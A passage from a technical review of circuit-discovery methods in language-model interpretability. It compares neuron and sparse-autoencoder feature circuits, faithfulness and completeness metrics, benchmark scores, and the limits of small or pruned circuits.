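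The comparison inside the MLP blocks is still fair, because attention also keeps running when the nodes are features on the MLP outputs. In that comparison, neurons and features do about equally well in Llama, and the neuron circuits do so without error nodes, each of which would contain 4,096 numbers. But the circuits of Marks and colleagues also had to include nodes for attention and for the residual stream, so the difference between 200 and 500 does not show that neurons are better.

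### Readability and cost

A small neuron circuit would be a poor substitute for a feature circuit if its neurons were hard to interpret. Human raters found Pythia-70M's features easier to interpret than its neurons, but Marks and colleagues counted any activation coordinate as a neuron, so the ratings do not establish how interpretable MLP activations are.

Arora and colleagues examined a 500-neuron circuit for subject-verb agreement across a prepositional phrase, using a language model's descriptions of each neuron. Some neurons fit the task well. One in layer 17 responds to plural nouns in several languages and is among the most important neurons at the subject. At the last word before the verb, the important neurons are in the final layers and help determine the verb form. Other neurons are harder to relate to the task. One in layer 30 has positive activations at the end of phrases like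 "Chen and Sandino" and negative activations on plural words in German and Ukrainian. Because the sign matters, each neuron needs two labels. One of the top neurons at the subject has a positive label about production processes in the chemical industry.

They did a similar exercise on how the model gets from Dallas to Austin when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The method returned 257 neurons, and they picked out 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions. Changing the activations of these neurons in groups mostly altered the answer as expected. For example, suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capital of another state. This is good evidence that some neurons have an understandable role, but weaker evidence that the other 234 do.

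Arora and colleagues admit that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. The edges between neurons are a bigger problem, since their best method, starting from the top 1,000 neurons, needed about 100,000 edges to exceed 80% faithfulness. They hope to group neurons and describe the groups automatically.

Neurons do have a clear advantage in that they come with the model and need no extra training. An early version of the paper by Marks and colleagues identified training SAEs as the main bottleneck in scaling their method. Public SAEs have eased this for popular open models, but each new model, and each stage of a model's training, would need its own set. Neurons also leave no reconstruction error, so they avoid the incentive to use worse SAEs that *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B* warned about.

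The large gap in circuit size therefore seems to come mostly from choosing the wrong coordinates. The remaining argument for features is that they are easier to interpret than neurons. Testing this would require blind ratings of features and MLP activations from the same agreement circuit, but Arora and colleagues offer selected examples instead.

### An agreement circuit of 18 neurons

Because neurons need no extra training, researchers can follow a circuit while the model learns. Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, did this for Pythia-1B and ten training runs of Pythia-410M, using sentence openings such as "The key to the cabinet". In the fully trained Pythia-1B, they describe a circuit of 18 neurons and one attention head. Ten neurons at the subject respond strongly to plural nouns, the head carries this information to the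 last word before the verb, and eight neurons there influence the choice of verb, some of them against agreement.

They used two scores, necessity and sufficiency, in place of faithfulness and completeness. Necessity is the share of the model's preference for the right verb that disappears when the circuit is mean-ablated. Ablation reduced the preference from 3.48 to 0.76, which gives a necessity of 2.72 / 3.48 = 78%. If the empty circuit has no preference, this corresponds to a completeness of 0.22. To measure sufficiency, they gave the circuit the values it takes on the sentence with the opposite grammatical number and left the rest of the model alone. The preference moved from 3.48 to −2.29, which is 83% of the way to a complete switch at −3.48.

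Sufficiency is easier to achieve than faithfulness because everything outside the circuit remains in place and can contribute. Yao and colleagues chose sufficiency because the complement of a single component is hard to define. Their 83% measures sufficiency, so it should not be plotted on a faithfulness curve.

They do not regard the circuit as the complete mechanism, because a second head and neurons at the preposition also carry information about number. They left out the first MLP block, although it may construct the number information, because ablating it at the subject severely damaged the model's general performance. They also made several choices by hand, adding a few neurons found by another method and then pruning 21 candidates to 18, and they do not claim that the result is the smallest or best circuit.

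The circuit generalises rather well. Its necessity was 73% and its sufficiency 82% on 80 sentences from Wikipedia, with similar values on other sentence structures. It failed when an adverb came just before the verb, as in "The guard near the doctors often". The head alone had a necessity of 67%, so an account restricted to MLP neurons can leave out a component with a large effect.

### Circuit size and model size

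Agreement is the only behaviour for which all these models have a circuit, so it might show how circuit size grows with model size.

| Model | What can be a node | Circuit size | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | features and error nodes, three SAEs per layer | about 100 | most of the score |
| Pythia-1B | MLP activations and heads on one route | 18 neurons, 1 head | 78% necessary, 83% sufficient |
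| Gemma-2-2B | features and error nodes, three SAEs per layer | about 500 | most of the score |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MLP activations | about 200 | nearly the whole score |
| Gemma-2-9B | features, four SAEs in all | 55 | score falls to 0 without them |

Only the two rows from Marks and colleagues come from roughly the same procedure. Between them, the number of parameters rises about 37-fold, from 70 million to 2.6 billion, and the number of nodes rises about fivefold. If this were a power law, circuit size would grow a little more slowly than the square root of model size, and a model with 8 billion parameters would need about 800 nodes. The circuits for Llama and Gemma-2-9B are much smaller, but they use different units and leave different parts of the model running, so they neither confirm nor refute the prediction.

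A power law fits any two points exactly, so the fit is not evidence for a power law. The two points also come from different kinds of SAE. Pythia's SAEs have 64 features for each coordinate of the activation vector, while Gemma's have 8, and the two use different activation functions. Width may not matter much, since Arora and colleagues found little difference between SAEs with about 16,000 and 65,000 features in Gemma-2-2B. The error nodes could matter more, because each one counts as a single node but contains 2,304 numbers in Gemma and 512 in Pythia.

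Depth is probably the biggest problem. A feature circuit with an SAE at every layer has to include a node at each layer that a piece of information passes through, even if no layer changes it. *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B* describes a case where a name needed its own feature in every SAE on the way to the output. Pythia-70M has 6 layers and Gemma-2-2B has 26. The scores skip the first third of the layers, which leaves about 4 in Pythia and 17 in Gemma, so the circuits have about 25 and 29 nodes per scored layer. Most of the fivefold rise in circuit size could come from counting the same information at more layers.

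Circuit size also changes during training. Yao and colleagues found that Pythia-1B had learned agreement after 2,000 of its 143,000 training steps, but its circuit kept changing long afterwards. The number of subject neurons needed to reach 50% on both of their scores was 42 at step 8,000, 21 at step 18,000 and about 41 at step 50,000. Circuits tended to shrink over training as a whole, but in two of the ten Pythia-410M runs the count rose sharply after a disruption in training. If the size of one model's circuit can double or halve with little change in behaviour, a fivefold difference between two unrelated models is weak evidence about the effect of model size.

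A better test would use one family of models trained on the same data, with the same units, ablations and sentences at every size. The Pythia family would suit this, and using MLP activations as the units would avoid having to train comparable SAEs. Ranking the neurons would be quick. Yao and colleagues took about 40 seconds on a single GPU to score every MLP neuron in Pythia-1B at one token position with RelP.

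## Later curves and what a high score leaves out

Comparing dozens of methods, tasks and models is awkward if every comparison involves two curves. In the benchmark MIB, Mueller and colleagues therefore adopted the faithfulness ratio of Marks and colleagues and reduced each curve to two numbers. If f(k) is the faithfulness of the circuit that keeps a share k of the model's edges, then

CPR = ∫₀¹ f(k) dk

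CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(k)| dk

The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the faithfulness curve, and higher is better. The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between that curve and the line at 1, and 0 is best. A method whose circuits had a faithfulness of 1.2 at every size would have a CPR of 1.2 and a CMD of 0.2. Leaving out units that work against the right answer can push faithfulness above 1, which improves CPR but worsens CMD.

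Mueller and colleagues measure faithfulness at ten sizes (0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 50% and 100% of the edges) and join the points with straight lines. Large circuits dominate CMD because sizes from 50% to 100% make up half of the range, while those from 0.1% to 1% make up less than a hundredth. Suppose method A reaches full faithfulness with 0.1% of the edges, while method B has zero faithfulness up to 1% and full faithfulness from 2% onwards. B needs 20 times as many edges, but its CMD is only 0.014, against 0 for A. CMD therefore barely reflects differences between small circuits, which matter most to anyone who wants a circuit small enough to read.

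MIB's ablation also differs from the original. It sets each ablated unit to its value on a counterfactual input with a different correct answer, so the empty circuit favors the wrong answer about as strongly as the full model favors the right one. A circuit that favors neither answer therefore scores about 0.5, whereas with mean ablation it would usually score about 0.

### The same method on different tasks

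Arora and colleagues added RelP to MIB's results for Llama 3.1 8B. The units here are attention heads and whole MLP blocks, which are much coarser than features or neurons. These are some of the CMD scores:

| Method | Indirect objects | Arithmetic | Multiple choice | ARC Easy | ARC Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG-inputs (edges) | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| Attribution patching (edges) | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
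| RelP | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| NAP-IG (nodes) | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Random edges | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |

A method that recovered nothing until it included the whole model would score 0.75, so randomly chosen edges recover almost nothing even when the circuit contains half of the model's edges.

EAP-IG-inputs ranks edges with integrated gradients, moving the whole input in steps from the counterfactual to the original. It is almost perfect on indirect objects (the "John gave a drink to" task), but on ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, its curve is on average 0.22 away from 1. Llama's accuracy does not explain the difference, since it is higher on ARC Challenge (79%) than on indirect objects (71%). A likelier cause is the variety of the science questions, because a single circuit has to handle questions about many different facts.

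NAP-IG applies integrated gradients to nodes and does far worse, scoring close to random on both ARC sets. Mueller and colleagues suggest this is because MIB counts a node as all the edges leaving it, so a node circuit cannot be as sparse as an edge circuit. If so, part of the gap comes from how the benchmark measures size.

RelP has the best or tied-best score on three tasks, but its average of 0.08 is the same as plain attribution patching's. Its clear advantage for single neurons does not carry over to these larger units.

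### The cost of the last few per cent

Computing the area under a faithfulness curve doesn't require choosing a target faithfulness, but claiming that a circuit "has 100 nodes" does. Elimadi (2026) found in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* that the choice of target can determine which of two models appears simpler.

Elimadi trained two copies of GPT-2 small further on the same billion tokens, one with ordinary training and one with adversarial training. In adversarial training, an attack shifts the token embeddings in directions that raise the loss, and the model learns to predict well despite the shift. Both copies still got over 99% of the indirect-object sentences right. Elimadi ranked the 32,491 edges of each copy with integrated gradients and tried circuit sizes that roughly doubled at each step. The table gives the smallest tested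 size that reached each target.

| Faithfulness target | Standard model | Adversarially trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 512 edges | 1,000 edges |
| 80% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 85% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 95% | 16,000 | 2,000 |

The standard model has the smaller circuit at 70%, but at 95% its circuit is eight times larger. Its first 1,000 edges, about 3% of the total, give a faithfulness of 0.87. Reaching 0.98 takes 16,000 edges, or half the graph. Between 2,000 and 8,000 edges, faithfulness rises only from 0.89 to 0.91, so a slightly different target or a little noise can change the reported size by thousands of edges.

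The factor of eight also depends on using the first circuit size at which faithfulness passes 95%. The adversarially trained model's faithfulness is 0.97 at 2,000 edges, 0.92 at 4,000 and 0.98 at 8,000. If faithfulness also had to stay above 95% at every larger size, the adversarially trained model would need 8,000 edges and the other model 16,000, a factor of two. The gap at 90% would still be fourfold under this stricter rule. Elimadi also found smaller circuits at 90% and 95% in the three other adversarially trained models that passed the study's checks, and in a pair trained on different text.

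When models are compared by area, the scale used for circuit size can change which one scores better. Elimadi's area uses a logarithmic scale, which gives small circuits more weight, and the standard model scores 0.87 against 0.60 for the adversarially trained model. Computing CMD, where lower is better, from the same points on MIB's linear scale reverses the order, with about 0.06 for the standard model and 0.04 for the adversarially trained one.

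Elimadi calls a subgraph with less than 85% faithfulness a partial subgraph and uses "circuit" only for those at or above that threshold. By that rule, the annotated feature circuits of Marks and colleagues, with a faithfulness of 0.21, would be partial subgraphs, though that study used different units and ablations.

### Reuse across examples and specificity to a task

Faithfulness is an average over a dataset. It does not show whether the same units matter on every example, or whether they matter just as much for unrelated tasks. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, examined both questions in five models with up to 4 billion parameters. Their six tasks were addition, Boolean logic, indirect objects, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and the two ARC sets.

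For each of 1,000 examples per task, they took the 10% of units with the highest attribution scores as that example's circuit. The units that appeared in at least half of these circuits formed the task circuit. They then measured three things, using 200 new examples for the two that involve accuracy:

- Reuse is the average share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task circuit.
- Necessity is the extra accuracy lost by setting the task circuit to zero, compared with zeroing a random set of the same size and type, as a share of normal accuracy.
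- The specificity gap is the accuracy a task loses when its own circuit is zeroed, minus the average loss from zeroing the other five tasks' circuits.

The results for heads and MLP blocks were almost the opposite of those for MLP activations. Each cell gives the integrated gradients figure first and the RelP figure second.

| Units | Median reuse | Average specificity gap |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and MLP blocks | 88.6%, 78.4% | 0.7, 5.4 points |
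| MLP activations | 3.9%, 4.5% | 29.4, 26.8 points |

Circuits of whole components recur from example to example, but removing the circuit for addition harms performance on science questions about as much as removing the circuit for science questions does. In Gemma-2-2B, this is because each task's circuit contains most of the model's MLP blocks and little else, and the model could do few tasks without those blocks. The model has 234 components, 26 of which are MLP blocks, and each example's circuit contains 24 components. With integrated gradients, an average of 20 to 24 of those 24 were MLP blocks on every task.

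Neuron circuits are specific, but few of their neurons recur. Noise probably explains some of this low reuse, since 10% of Gemma's neurons is about 24,000 per example, and many of those must have little effect. But reuse was much lower for neurons than for components at every size Li and Subramani tried, down to 1%. Mean ablation gave the same overall pattern as zero ablation.

The ranking method strongly affected which components were in a circuit. Li and Subramani measured overlap as the number of shared units divided by the number of units in either circuit. For the same task, the component circuits from integrated gradients and RelP had an overlap of 0.23, while the circuits from integrated gradients for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56.

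Li and Subramani interpret the shared components more favourably, suggesting that a model may have general machinery that it applies to many tasks. The overlap would then be a fact about the model worth studying, but a component circuit would still reveal little about what distinguishes one task from another.

### Feature circuits on the same tests

Li and Subramani tested whether features in Gemma-2-2B are both reusable and specific, using one SAE on the residual stream after each layer. They found that feature circuits behaved much like neuron circuits.

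| | Features | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Average size of a task circuit | 226 | 2,242 |
| Average reuse | 17.3% | 9.4% |
| Necessity on addition, colours and ARC | 0.57–0.75 | 0.61–1.03 |
| Specificity gap, as a share of normal accuracy | 28.3% | 29.7% |

Most of the difference in reuse comes from addition, where it was 41% for features and 4% for neurons.

The tenfold difference in size is weaker evidence for features than it looks. Li and Subramani took the top 10% of all neurons in the model, but the top 10% of only those features whose activation differed between the two contrasting inputs. This gives about 24,000 neurons per example and 1,100 to 3,100 features, so the selection rule alone makes the neuron circuits 8 to 22 times larger at the start. A smaller set of neurons might have had the same effect. The 226 features are also not comparable with the 500 nodes of Marks and colleagues,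 because Li and Subramani count a unit once however many token positions it acts at.

The SAE errors were held at their normal values throughout. At one layer the errors contained 53% of the variance, so a model without its circuit features could still use a lot of information.

For indirect objects, removing the 256 features that most examples shared left accuracy at 100%. Removing each example's own top features instead lowered the log probability of the correct name by 12 to 20, making the name at least 100,000 times less likely. Li and Subramani conclude that the shared features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name differ between examples. Subject-verb agreement may be an easier case, since one feature for plural nouns can serve thousands of sentences.

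### Rewording the task

A circuit can also be faithful to a dataset because it combines several mechanisms. In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) mixed two tasks, addition and entity binding. An entity-binding prompt lists which object is in which box and then asks for the contents of one box. In each search, they looked for one circuit in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and kept 5% of the edges.

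| Examples used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The circuit from the mixture scores at least as well on each task as the circuit made for that task, and it is impossible to tell from its scores that it contains two mechanisms. Of its edges, 28% are in both single-task circuits, 15% are only in the addition circuit, 55% are only in the entity binding circuit, and 2% are in neither.

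Rai and colleagues then looked for the same problem within single tasks. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the grammar, the complexity or the subject matter, and found a circuit for each variant in up to three models. They counted a circuit as failing to transfer to another variant if it scored lower there than that variant's own circuit, by more than sampling noise could explain. Of 136 pairs, 43 transferred in both directions, 86 in one direction and 7 in neither.

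Many of these failures may be small, since any detectable drop counts as a failure, but some are severe. In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit found on questions about the first object in the list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on such questions and 0.27 on questions about the eighth, which differ only in which box they ask about. By contrast, circuits for the sequence-completion task, where the model continues a repeated pattern, transferred in both directions for all nine pairs.

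Edge overlap between two circuits poorly predicts whether they transfer. The median overlap was 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways, 0.55 for pairs that transferred only one way, and 0.45 for pairs that failed both ways.

The proposed remedy is to group the examples by their attribution scores and then find a circuit for each group. This grouping largely separated the two variants in all seven pairs that failed both ways. In four of them, the resulting circuits clearly covered different variants, whereas random groups showed a boundary in two. For the other 129 pairs, the groups were not consistently more informative than random ones, so the method can detect large differences but not subtle ones.

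### Circuits fitted to a linear stand-in

Methods that avoid interventions altogether raise a different problem. Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, record a model's activations on many inputs and predict each unit from a weighted sum of earlier units. With the activations in a matrix X and the weights in a matrix A, their method, CircuitLasso, minimises

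‖X − AᵀX‖² + λ‖A‖₁

The second term pushes most weights to zero, and the remaining weights are the edges of the circuit. CircuitLasso needs one forward pass per input and no gradients through the language model, which makes large sets of SAE features computationally practical.

The regression minimises a linear stand-in's error in predicting the activations, and this error does not measure what the language model does when everything outside the circuit is ablated. If a plural subject activates one feature in an early layer and another in a later layer, the early feature will predict the later one even without influencing it, and the regression may add an edge between them. Yin and colleagues call their equations a surrogate and acknowledge that methods which optimise faithfulness directly offer guarantees that theirs lacks.

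The main accuracy test for CircuitLasso counts how many edges differ between the recovered circuit and the true one. It uses InterpBench, a collection of small models, each trained to contain a known circuit. CircuitLasso was about as accurate as integrated gradients and much faster. The curves for this test plot structural error and running time, so they cannot be compared with a faithfulness curve.

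Known circuits let researchers check whether a method found the right parts, which faithfulness doesn't measure. Mueller and colleagues included a model with a known circuit in MIB and scored each method by how often it ranked a true edge above a false one, where guessing would give about 0.5. Patching every edge exactly scored 0.28, although the same method had the best CMD (0.02) on the indirect object task in GPT-2 small. Mueller and colleagues suspect that the weak results came partly from using fewer examples, because exact patching is slow. Models with a planted circuit are also much simpler than ordinary language models, so a method that succeeds on them may still fail on ordinary ones.

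### Models trained to have small circuits

In *Weight-Sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried to make the model itself easier to interpret. They trained small transformers with most weights fixed at zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections. They then pruned the models to the parts needed for simple tasks, such as closing a Python string with the right quotation mark. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those from ordinary models with a similar loss, and people could follow many of them connection by connection. But the sparse models were less capable for their size, and the researchers had difficulty scaling them beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping them interpretable.

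A reply to this work objected that pruning can find small, readable circuits that misrepresent the model. Pruning searches for any subset that performs the task, and the model may not normally rely on that subset alone.

An invented example shows how serious this can be. Suppose units X and Z each add 3 to the score, unit Y subtracts 3, and the empty circuit scores 0. The full model then scores 3. A circuit containing only X also scores 3, so its faithfulness is 1. The rest of the model, Y and Z, scores 0, so completeness is 0, the ideal value. The circuit also passes the stricter test of Wang and colleagues, because removing X reduces both the circuit's score and the model's to 0. But a circuit containing only Z gets the same results. The two circuits have no unit in common, and both omit Y, which cancels the contribution of either X or Z in the full model.
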